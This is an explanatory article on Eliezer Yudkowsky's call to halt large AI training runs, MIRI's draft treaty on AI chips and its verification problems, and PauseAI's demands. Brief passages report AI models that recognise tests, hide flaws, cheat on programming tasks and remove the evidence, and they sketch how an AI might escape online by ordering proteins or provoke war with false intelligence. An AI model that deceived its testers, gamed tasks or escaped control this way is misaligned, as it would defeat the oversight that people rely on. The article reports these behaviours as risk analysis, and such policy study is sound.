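# Eliezer Yudkowsky and pause advocates on shutting down AI data centers

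## Yudkowsky's call to shut down large GPU clusters, by force if necessary

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American decision theorist who wants governments to stop the training of more capable AI worldwide, because he expects it to kill everyone on Earth. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has worked since 2001 on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. TIME's author page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, describes him as widely regarded as a founder of the field. In March 2023 he wrote in TIME that states should shut down the large computing facilities where companies train AI, and be ready to use airstrikes to destroy any that defied the ban. MIRI later turned the idea into a draft treaty, and groups such as PauseAI campaign for their own versions of a halt.

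A modern AI model is mostly a long list of numbers, hundreds of billions of them in the larger models. In a training run, a fairly short program adjusts these numbers again and again until the model produces fluent text. Nobody picks the individual numbers or can tell from them what the model will do. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Training a leading model keeps thousands of AI chips busy for weeks or months. These chips are specialised for this kind of arithmetic, and most of them are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Companies connect thousands of them into clusters in data centers, and the finished model runs on the same sort of hardware. Anyone who wants to stop training can therefore target the chips, which are expensive, come mostly from one company (Nvidia) and are housed in large buildings.

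### The six-month pause letter

Yudkowsky's essay responded to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies. The institute asked all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the labs did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

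The pause requested in the open letter was narrower than much of the coverage suggested. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that existing products could stay on the market, most AI research could continue, and the pause would affect only the very few companies able to train models at the scale it covered. The institute's staff suggested using the total computation in a training run as a workable proxy for the resulting model's power. They also conceded that the governance measures they listed would take longer than six months, and hoped the pause would build the political will for them.

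Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, but Yudkowsky did not. Writing in TIME on 29 March, he said that six months was better than nothing and that he respected the signatories, but he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. More than sixty years had passed between the first work on AI and the systems of 2023, and he guessed that making superhuman AI safe could well take at least half that long. A six-month pause would cover one sixtieth of a thirty-year effort.

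### The argument for a worldwide halt

The essay is about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky allows that someone could in principle build one that cares about people, but his first premise is that nobody knows how. Training adjusts a model's numbers until its outputs look right, which gives programmers no place to write in concern for human life. A superintelligence without that concern would pursue some other end and, without needing to hate people, would treat them as obstacles or useful raw material. He compares a contest between humans and such an AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. He also describes one way an AI confined to the internet might get out, by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that already make proteins to order. He thought the companies had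 no adequate plan, since OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment research and DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had no plan at all.

Yudkowsky's second premise is that engineers can't solve these problems by the usual trial and error, because the first serious failure would kill the people who could have learned from it. His later essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) gives a fuller argument. It says that methods for controlling today's systems have been tried only on those systems, and that some will fail when the system is much smarter than its overseers. Tests might not reveal these failures, because an AI that knew it was being tested could hide the problem until it no longer had to. He points out that recent models often do recognise tests, and that they sometimes cheat on a programming task and then remove the evidence.

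The third premise is that even if a company accepted all this, its restraint would change very little. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that many researchers privately expect a catastrophe but carry on because they expect the others to. In the 2026 essay, he argues that if Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him, and if Google's founders closed it, the researchers would take jobs elsewhere. If a government ruined one AI company, he argues, the others would buy the chips that company would have bought, because Nvidia sells everything it can make. He thinks shutting down 5% of AI research would delay the catastrophe slightly and save no one.

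From these premises he concludes that the stop must be worldwide, because a superintelligence trained in Iceland would kill people in every other country too, and indefinite, because nobody can say when the alignment problem will be solved. When some American politicians asked him about a proposed national ban on new data centers, he told them it would have to apply worldwide, and they later added a restriction on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. The third premise is by far the least controversial. The Future of Life Institute's staff also believed that the labs would welcome a pause but felt unable to start one alone. A reader can accept that premise and support only the pause letter or ordinary regulation. Yudkowsky goes further because he is nearly certain of the first two.

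His demands in TIME were these:

- Shut down all the large GPU clusters.
- End all the large training runs.
- Put a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower it over the years.
- Make no exceptions for governments or militaries.
- Reach immediate agreements between countries, so that the banned work cannot move abroad.
- Track all GPUs sold.
- If intelligence shows that a country outside the agreement is building a cluster, fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".
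- Make it explicit in diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear states will accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

The compute cap has to fall because training methods improve. If better algorithms halve the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability, an unchanged cap permits a more capable model than before, and regulators must halve the cap to keep the same limit on ability. Yudkowsky named no starting figure and did not define "large". He considered one exemption, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and never to the point where it starts to talk or plan. He would have dropped the exemption at once if it complicated the negotiations.

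### Lawful and unlawful force

The essay came up at a White House press briefing, where a Fox News reporter asked about its prediction that everyone on Earth will die. Readers of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, the copy of the essay on the discussion site LessWrong, shared a clip of the exchange. Much of the hostility to the essay was about the airstrike clause. One LessWrong reader reported that people inside a leading AI lab mostly thought Yudkowsky came across as a lunatic, and added that most people respond badly to calls for dropping bombs. Vice reported in *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* that he wanted governments to "threaten to nuke" countries that continued the research. In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in Andreessen Horowitz's *Why AI Will Save the World*, described the position of people who fear AI as already "calling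 for physical violence".

Vice's version is wrong, because the essay doesn't propose using nuclear weapons or threatening to use them. Yudkowsky also objects to the looser paraphrase that he called for bombing data centers, and says his opponents made the phrase up. This objection is weaker, since an airstrike on a data center is a bombing. But the paraphrase omits that he was writing about states enforcing an existing ban against a facility built in violation of it, so someone who reads only the paraphrase could easily think he meant an attack by an individual.

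Yudkowsky answered the charge that he was advocating violence on 30 March, in the first of two addenda. He argued that all law rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail and the police may shoot those who try to escape. He said an effective treaty may likewise lead to sanctions that starve families, or to war. He thought honest advocates should say this openly, and he resented critics who punished him for doing so. Common usage already distinguishes lawful from unlawful force, which is why few people call a tax system violence even though armed officers can enforce it.

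Yudkowsky returned to the distinction between lawful force and private violence in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, soon after a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* described the attack, drawing on the criminal complaint. Yudkowsky wrote that good law uses force that people can predict and therefore avoid, and that comes from a few known sources. He wants force to back a rule such as one that confines the specialised chips to a limited number of data centers under international supervision and bans anyone from using them to push AI towards superintelligence. He argued that private violence could not enforce such a ban, even for someone without scruples, because a ban has to work everywhere and an attack on one executive or one building leaves every other company running.

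This second argument is stronger. It follows from the third premise of the 2023 essay and gives someone who fully believes in the danger a reason to stay peaceful, whatever their morals. The lawful-force argument has a weakness, which one reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* found. Force used by a state isn't necessarily predictable. States can act capriciously, and when Parliament fought Charles I in the English Civil War, the side that broke with the Crown was also defending known rules. Still, the two arguments together answer the accusation that he was inciting individuals. They are a much weaker answer to the harder complaint about countries that never agreed to the law.

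### Countries that never signed, and the Osirak precedent

A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, but Yudkowsky's airstrike clause expressly covers a country "outside the agreement". This quickly became the centre of the argument on LessWrong. Defenders compared the plan to the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, which they thought had reduced conflict by making the consequences clear. Opponents replied that a strike on a non-member would not enforce anything that country had accepted. One called it preventive war, no different in kind from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Another noted that states have rarely used force even over breaches of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that its legality was highly questionable when they did. Defenders fairly responded that governments have long kept airstrikes on nuclear enrichment plants among their options without needing to believe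 that one more nuclear power would end the human race.

In his addendum of 31 March, Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only their signatories and that an alliance that threatened non-signatories would be doing something extraordinary. But he cited Israel's June 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. Without that raid, he wrote, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

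The history shows that a state can wreck a facility it fears, in a country that has not consented, without starting a general war. But as a legal model it is close to the reverse of Yudkowsky's plan, because Israel was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and bombed a member, Iraq. The UN Security Council condemned the attack in *Resolution 487 (1981)*, and its voting record shows all fifteen members in favour, including the United States. The Council also noted that Iraq had belonged to the treaty since 1970 and accepted international inspection of all its nuclear work, while Israel had never joined.

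It is unclear whether the raid worked. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used new Iraqi sources to reconstruct the programme and found mixed effects. The attack pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb, but it also set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Ten years later, despite waste and inefficiency, Iraq stood on the threshold of nuclear capability. According to a similar account from Harvard's Belfer Center, the reactor was meant to build up Iraqi know-how and was never intended to make plutonium for weapons. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, also doubts that the strike delayed Iraq much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material. Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* (2024) goes further and concludes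 that the attack accelerated the Iraqi effort. On this evidence, Yudkowsky's claim about 1990 is much too confident. A country that lost a data center might react as Iraq did and build the next one in secret. The parallel isn't exact, though, because the country would first have to find thousands of replacement chips, and under Yudkowsky's plan someone would be tracking every chip sold.

In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict. They forced the sites offline and interrupted banking and payments across the region. American or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data center in Tehran the same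 month, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*. An attacker can disable a data center without reaching the server halls, because the cooling equipment stands outside and the computers can't run without it. A conventional strike would therefore very likely take a data center offline. But these countries were already at war and nobody was trying to stop a training run, so the attacks don't show how a government would respond to such a strike in peacetime. One expert whom Kahn cites has suggested missile defence for data centers in the Gulf.

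### The risk of nuclear war

The most serious objection concerns countries that can retaliate. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* was also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. One reader there was alarmed that a prominent figure was asking governments to commit in advance to striking nuclear powers.

The problem is easiest to see with the roles reversed. If China, sincerely afraid of AI, gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and threatened to bomb Silicon Valley's data centers otherwise, Washington would almost certainly refuse. It would suspect a bluff and expect giving in to invite more ultimatums, from China and then from others. It might well speed up its AI work in search of a defense, with less care for safety, and move the computers out of reach of bombers. At the deadline,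 China could back down and lose credibility, or attack and risk nuclear war. A broad treaty improves matters for its members, but the coalition would still be in China's position when dealing with a nuclear-armed country that stayed outside.

Two more considerations count against the threat. A world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI could try many other measures first, such as spending enormous sums on alignment research or cutting a holdout off from chips and the internet, and AI would be less dangerous in such a world. A hostile AI that wanted the great powers to destroy one another could also exploit the policy by convincing the coalition that Russia had a hidden cluster, even if none existed. The false intelligence about Iraqi weapons in 2003 suggests that this can be done.

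A little arithmetic shows where the two sides part. Let *q* be the chance that the rogue data center would cause human extinction if left alone, and *s* the chance that destroying it prevents this. Let *r* be the chance that the strike sets off a nuclear war, and *h* the share of humanity that such a war would kill. Roughly, and counting only people now alive, the strike saves lives on average when

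*q* × *s* > *r* × *h*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *s* and *h* are each one half. If *q* is 95%, the strike is worth it at any risk of nuclear war below 95%. If *q* is 1%, the risk of war has to stay under 1%. Counting future generations increases the left-hand side, since extinction would prevent all of them from living and a nuclear war might not. Some LessWrong commenters thought the answer depended entirely on *q*, and that Yudkowsky's proposal was deranged at 1% and obvious at 50%. Others said 10% was enough to justify it. At least one critic agreed that the danger was important but disputed *s*, because he did not believe that bombing foreign clusters would make AI much safer. Osirak is evidence for his view.

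Some of Yudkowsky's replies bear on *r*. In the addendum of 31 March he ruled out first use of nuclear weapons, saying he wants to keep the taboo against it, and explained that the risk he meant was retaliation by the other side. He then argued for saying everything in advance. In his example, the United States, Britain and China believe that a large Russian cluster could kill their populations, and they will destroy it even if Russia has promised a nuclear response. The worst possible situation is then one in which Russia expects them to back down. He holds that this is true even if the three governments are mistaken about AI, and he is right that the point doesn't depend on his view of extinction. Advance warning addresses wars that begin in misunderstanding, but it does little about the ultimatum problem, where the threatened country understands the message and refuses anyway.

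*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* has a more favourable example. North Korea, with about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. Yudkowsky would have diplomats tell its government, sincerely, that it is terrifying both the United States and China, and that conventional weapons will destroy the data center unless the government shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would answer with nuclear weapons, because its leaders know how that would end for them. This is ordinary deterrence, and it answers the objection, at least for a weak state facing every great power at once. He then asks what follows if he is wrong and North Korea does retaliate, and replies that no sane world would let fear of those bombs break the arrangement protecting all life on Earth. This reply no longer relies on deterrence. It is true if *q* is near 100%, but that is the premise in dispute.

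In the 2023 addendum, Yudkowsky admitted that he did not expect governments to adopt the plan and that he expected everyone to die. This answers the complaint that he was naive about politics, but it too does not change the odds of a nuclear war.

The United States and China, rather than Russia or North Korea, are the hardest cases for Yudkowsky's plan. Vice observed in 2023 that these were the two countries racing to build AI, and that an airstrike by either on the other would start a war. Yudkowsky has no way to coerce them, so his plan works only if both join the agreement before anyone issues a threat. This is why he insisted from the beginning that China would have to see the United States giving up the technology itself and seeking no advantage.

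## The treaty on AI chips proposed by Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares, by then MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and knowledge at all like today's, every human being will die. They therefore want all large concentrations of AI chips put under international supervision, so that nobody can use them to train more capable AI. Because nobody knows how many chips it takes to be dangerous, they want a low limit, and suggest that monitoring might begin at more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024.

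Two documents turn the policy into legal text. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the book's website. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a revision of that draft, published in November 2025 by four members of MIRI's technical governance team. It keeps most of the articles but changes who would be in charge. Both texts double the book's limit, from eight GPUs to 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024. According to a note in the website draft, the higher limit is probably safe for some time yet.

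| | Website draft | MIRI paper |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 seats: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries | The United States and China, with room to add others |
| Most council decisions | Majority vote | Every member must agree |
| Approval of a medium-sized training run | Automatic after 30 days, unless the agency objects or extends the period | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
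| Inspection of a suspected secret site | Majority vote | Every member must agree |
| Restricted research | Any improvement to the methods behind leading models | Improvements that would bring general AI significantly closer to superintelligence or greatly cut the computation it needs |

Scher and colleagues give the United States and China control because no agreement works without them. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years. But their inspection rule is flawed because either country could veto an inspection of its own data centers. The other would then have to rely on its spies, and if they reported a secret training run, the remaining options would be sanctions or force. The 15-seat council avoids this problem, but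 it could outvote the United States or China, and neither is likely to accept that.

### How the agreement would work

Both texts would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times that much. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need approval and would have to submit its code and let officials examine its data. Under the MIRI paper, it could use only training methods from an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Models that predate the agreement could be trained further with at most 10^23 FLOP, because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025 and anyone can download many of them. Officials could grant exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

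Member countries would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, register it and bring it into a declared site. A big data center could stay where it is, in private hands, with inspectors inside. The owner of a small cluster would usually have to move the chips to a supervised building and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. The texts forbid anyone to split a cluster or rotate it between sites to avoid having it counted.

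Officials would track new chips from the factory through testing, packaging and sale to installation at a declared site. This is feasible because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, two or three firms dominate the memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan's disputed status complicates matters, but Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for chips.

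Inspectors would check what the chips at the declared sites were doing. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections than running one, so a data center with slow cables could run a finished model but not train a new one.

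Running existing models would remain legal, so people could keep using the versions of ChatGPT that existed when the agreement began. Non-members could not buy AI chips, so continued access would be a reason to join. But if inspectors could not determine what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and the inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. The MIRI paper also raises the possibility of hardware that would let the council disable chips remotely.

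Enforcement normally starts with trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail or time is too short, a member may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A single member may act on credible evidence, without prior approval, against members or non-members. It need not prove that anyone meant to build superintelligence, because under the treaty's definitions any unauthorised development beyond the limits is presumed to have that aim. It must publish its reasons, say what would make it stop, limit harm to civilians where practical, and not annex territory. The council reviews each action.

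Members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. Non-members have made no such promise, so the dispute over Yudkowsky's airstrike clause also applies here. A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and it remains a possible target afterwards. Abecassis fairly describes the plan as a defensive military coalition.

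### Is 16 chips too low a limit?

An obvious objection to the limit is that it treats a small laboratory as a threat to humanity. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page on the book's website, confirms that the proposal would do this. It argues that setting the limit too high would kill everyone, which is far worse than frustrating a few people with interesting projects by setting it too low. It also points out that nine H100s cost at least $270,000, so the rule wouldn't affect someone with a few gaming cards. The rule would still affect university groups and start-ups, and the argument from unequal stakes persuades only readers who already think that a somewhat larger cluster might end the world.

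Scher and colleagues have a better argument, which is that the chip limit makes the training ban enforceable. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them perform 16 × 9.9 × 10^14, or roughly 1.6 × 10^16. At that speed, reaching 10^24 FLOP takes

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds,

or two years. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 40% utilisation the same run takes five years. (Scher and colleagues also arrive at two years, by assuming 50% utilisation in a less precise number format that doubles the chip's speed.) Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore break the ban in principle, but it would be a very slow way to do it.

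The limit is much less effective at enforcing the lower ceiling on training existing models. Sixteen H100s would reach that ceiling, 10^23 FLOP, in about ten weeks at full speed, or six months at 40%. A small group could download a powerful model and illegally train it past the ceiling without owning enough chips to prompt an inspection. The proposal leaves room for a limit of eight, but that would only double the time needed.

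Other advocates of international controls would set the compute threshold much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, four of which specify a threshold. MIRI's ban has the lowest, and the other three start at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. MIRI wants a safety margin because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because the same amount of computation produces a more capable model every year.

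### Efficiency gains and the research ban

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 FLOP in about 4.2 years, since 3^4.2 ≈ 100. 16 H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so anyone with half a million dollars' worth of chips could by then train, without permission, a model as capable as those the agreement was written to forbid.

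Regulators could lower the thresholds, and both texts let the agency's head do so immediately, for up to 30 days, when delay would be dangerous. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the available controls, concludes that caps on training computation need continual adjustment and eventually have to be supplemented with tests of what models can do. But the chip limit can't keep falling for long. To keep people with unmonitored chips from gaining the same ability, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would then have to inspect ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

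They therefore want to restrict the research that produces the gains. The ban would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips. It would also forbid funding, teaching or publishing this work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

The treaty's drafters largely accept the objection that restricting research is illiberal. They say it is normally a bad idea, but defend it here as the only way to stop AI capabilities from rising under a fixed cap. They cite precedents such as the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen had worked it out. This precedent is legally uncertain because the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates free speech. In 1979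 the US government went to court to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Court could rule.

The argument that the ban is necessary is sound if the aim is a halt lasting decades. The claim that the ban can stay narrow is harder to believe, because AI companies and chip designers spend much of their effort on better training methods and more efficient chips. A technique developed for an approved medical model may also improve a general one.

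Enforcement would also be difficult. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The website draft would also monitor their whereabouts, but the MIRI paper drops this provision. These measures might well stop large projects, but Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach to AI unnoticed. Interviews would also miss research done by existing AI models on chips licensed to run them. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that such models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. Models have improved greatly since, and that judgement now looks out of date.

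The threefold figure may be far too low. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the computation needed to match an ability earlier models already had might fall sixtyfold a year ("catch-up" progress). At that rate the hundredfold drop would take less than 14 months. This strengthens the case for restricting research, but it also makes the agreement more fragile, because even if a ban cut the yearly gain from sixtyfold to threefold, the hundredfold drop would still take only 4.2 years.

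### Can inspectors find hidden chips?

A country could cheat by signing the agreement and declaring only some of its chips. MIRI responds that chips leave many traces. Governments can require owners to report them, review several years of sales records, question the technicians who build data centers, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. These methods should work well against a company hiding chips from its own government, but if the government itself is hiding them, other countries have to rely mainly on intelligence, defectors and records kept abroad.

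Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, examined what each method of physical detection can find as facilities get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container. One program that searches satellite images for data centers found all those above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected if their owners actively concealed them. They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on one open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

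Scher and colleagues do not really dispute this. They expect 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find, say it is unclear whether 1,000 would be, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Their timetable conflicts with the 120-day deadline, because they expect to register clusters of 16 to 100 chips only by the second year. At the speed they assume, a cluster of 99 H100s could finish six banned training runs in two years. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need just over a day per run, and in a year it could train a single model with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 300 times the legal maximum.

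Such a site would need a source of chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Gaming hardware is another possible source. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* points out that some consumer GPUs can stand in for data center chips.

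On balance, the objection succeeds against the 16-chip rule, which nobody could reliably enforce on a determined government, but it is weaker against the agreement as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is feasible to track new chips. If tracking works, a cheating country would have only the chips it hid at the start, which typically last a few years. Hidden chips would therefore be most dangerous early on, unless algorithms improved fast enough to outweigh the loss of chips as they wore out.

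### Two governments in control

An authority that supervises every large computer cluster and monitors scientists would be useful to a tyrant. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from making their rule permanent. Scher and colleagues add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear research, and that narrow powers, transparency and shared international control would limit abuse.

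This comparison fits awkwardly with MIRI's main thesis. If nobody can make a superintelligence obey, the present course ends in extinction and the ten people never rule. The reply is most persuasive to readers who are more optimistic than MIRI about alignment. For other readers, the case for accepting the risk of tyranny is that extinction is worse.

The two-member council, one of whose members is a one-party state, makes the worry more concrete. The agreement has no end date and every change needs consensus, so either country could keep the restrictions in force after the other believed the problem was solved. The authors suggest reasonable conditions for lifting them, including many years of success in alignment research, but the text doesn't require the council to act once those conditions are met. The website draft spreads power more widely, though a single country's objection could block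 an amendment there too.

### Verification technology in late 2026

MIRI does not appear to have replaced the November 2025 text. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) still presents it as the institute's example of an agreement, and the conference version that Scher and colleagues published in July keeps the same thresholds and two-member council.

The tools for checking chip use have advanced, but from a low base. The November paper estimated that on-chip controls able to resist a capable government would take another two to five years to develop. In an August report for TIME, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) described a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) records that more than 100 researchers and engineers from the wider field met in May to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence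 about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. Amodo, a company developing verification equipment, wants many more teams. It also wants a group of testers who would decide how to test the equipment, try to defeat it, and publish all their results, including the negative ones.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method for recording all the data that passes between a data center's clusters and the outside world. Inspectors could later use this record as raw evidence to check an operator's account of its work. The method does not help inspectors find secret clusters. Scher acknowledged in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that telling harmless AI work from dangerous work remains difficult.

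On 1 December 2026, David (in Somerville) reviewed this research on LessWrong in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, stressing that he is not an expert. He concluded that the tools are not ready, so if governments agreed to stop training now, they would probably have to switch data centers off and use inspectors and satellites to check compliance. Under MIRI's power-off rule, that could include data centers that only run existing models. ChatGPT would still be legal, but much of the hardware that runs it might have to stay off until the verification tools were ready.

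## What PauseAI and other campaigners for a halt demand

PauseAI, an international campaign group, wants voters to raise the subject of a halt with politicians. Without that pressure, a politician who privately agrees with the treaty text MIRI writes has little reason to act. Joep Meindertsma, now a board member, founded PauseAI in 2023 with a server on the chat platform Discord, and only a handful of people came to its first protest that May. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, worked for about ten years in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, before he built up the group's French branch.

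In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, published in mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes illustrated the group's strategy with a conference it held in the European Parliament that February. One MEP, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the campaigners but asked for more public support. To build that support, PauseAI organises marches, trains volunteers, briefs politicians and runs an online tool that lets a supporter email a representative in under a minute. It has national groups in more than 15 countries and had spent less than $600,000 in three years. About 300 people joined its London march in February 2026, which went from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that a PauseAI rally on 21 November drew around 1,000. The crowds are growing but are still tiny for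 a movement that hopes to change the policy of great powers.

PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation from PauseAI and has its own approach. In the LessWrong discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, one reader doubted that the public can tell the two apart, and said that each therefore gets credit and blame for what the other does. In the same discussion, a director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI.

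The wider movement is even more mixed. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists a nurses' union, climate groups and the Women's March among the partners for a walkout on 20 October 2026. On 5 December, Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK led hundreds of people through London, partly over the environmental impact of data centers. One LessWrong reader passed on a warning that more skilled political operators could take over such a coalition. AI companies might set up a sham body to regulate themselves, win an exemption for their own "alignment research" and continue working while the rules restricted everyone else. PauseAI's safeguards are a single clear demand and a charter for its branches, and it can withdraw its name from any branch that breaks the charter. This may keep PauseAI itself on course, but it does not let the group control its allies.

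### The proposal

PauseAI has revised its demands several times. PauseAI (2024) asked for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. A model counted as more powerful if it had over 10^12 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), took over 10^25 FLOP to train, or was likely to be more capable than GPT-4. In February 2025, PauseAI kept both figures but stopped naming GPT-4, and instead counted models expected to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects (PauseAI, 2025). GPT-4 had scored about 86%, so the capability threshold changed very little.

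Both versions call for a treaty and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers could train general AI above the limits only if they could guarantee its safety. Before releasing a model, they would also need independent testers to check it for dangerous capabilities and the agency to approve it. To catch forbidden training runs, governments would track GPUs, inspect data centers and chip factories, monitor energy use and encourage whistleblowers. Narrow systems, such as software that diagnoses cancer from images, would be exempt from the ban.

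The agency would also have to approve smaller training runs, and PauseAI suggests 1 billion parameters as the point where this begins. That is very low. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and developers use at least 20 tokens per parameter. A model with a billion parameters then needs about

6 × 10^9 × (20 × 10^9) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP,

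which 16 H100s could perform in about two hours. MIRI would ban large runs sooner than PauseAI would, but it would let anyone do this one without asking.

PauseAI wants democratic control even over safe systems, because it thinks superintelligence is too powerful for one company or country to control. In April, PauseAI (2026) specified that a large enough coalition of countries could veto the release of a safe superhuman system, and could object to its instructions or to the values its makers had given it. Solving the alignment problem would therefore not be enough to end the pause. Governments would still have to agree on what the system was for, which could take a long time.

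### What a GPT-4 limit means now

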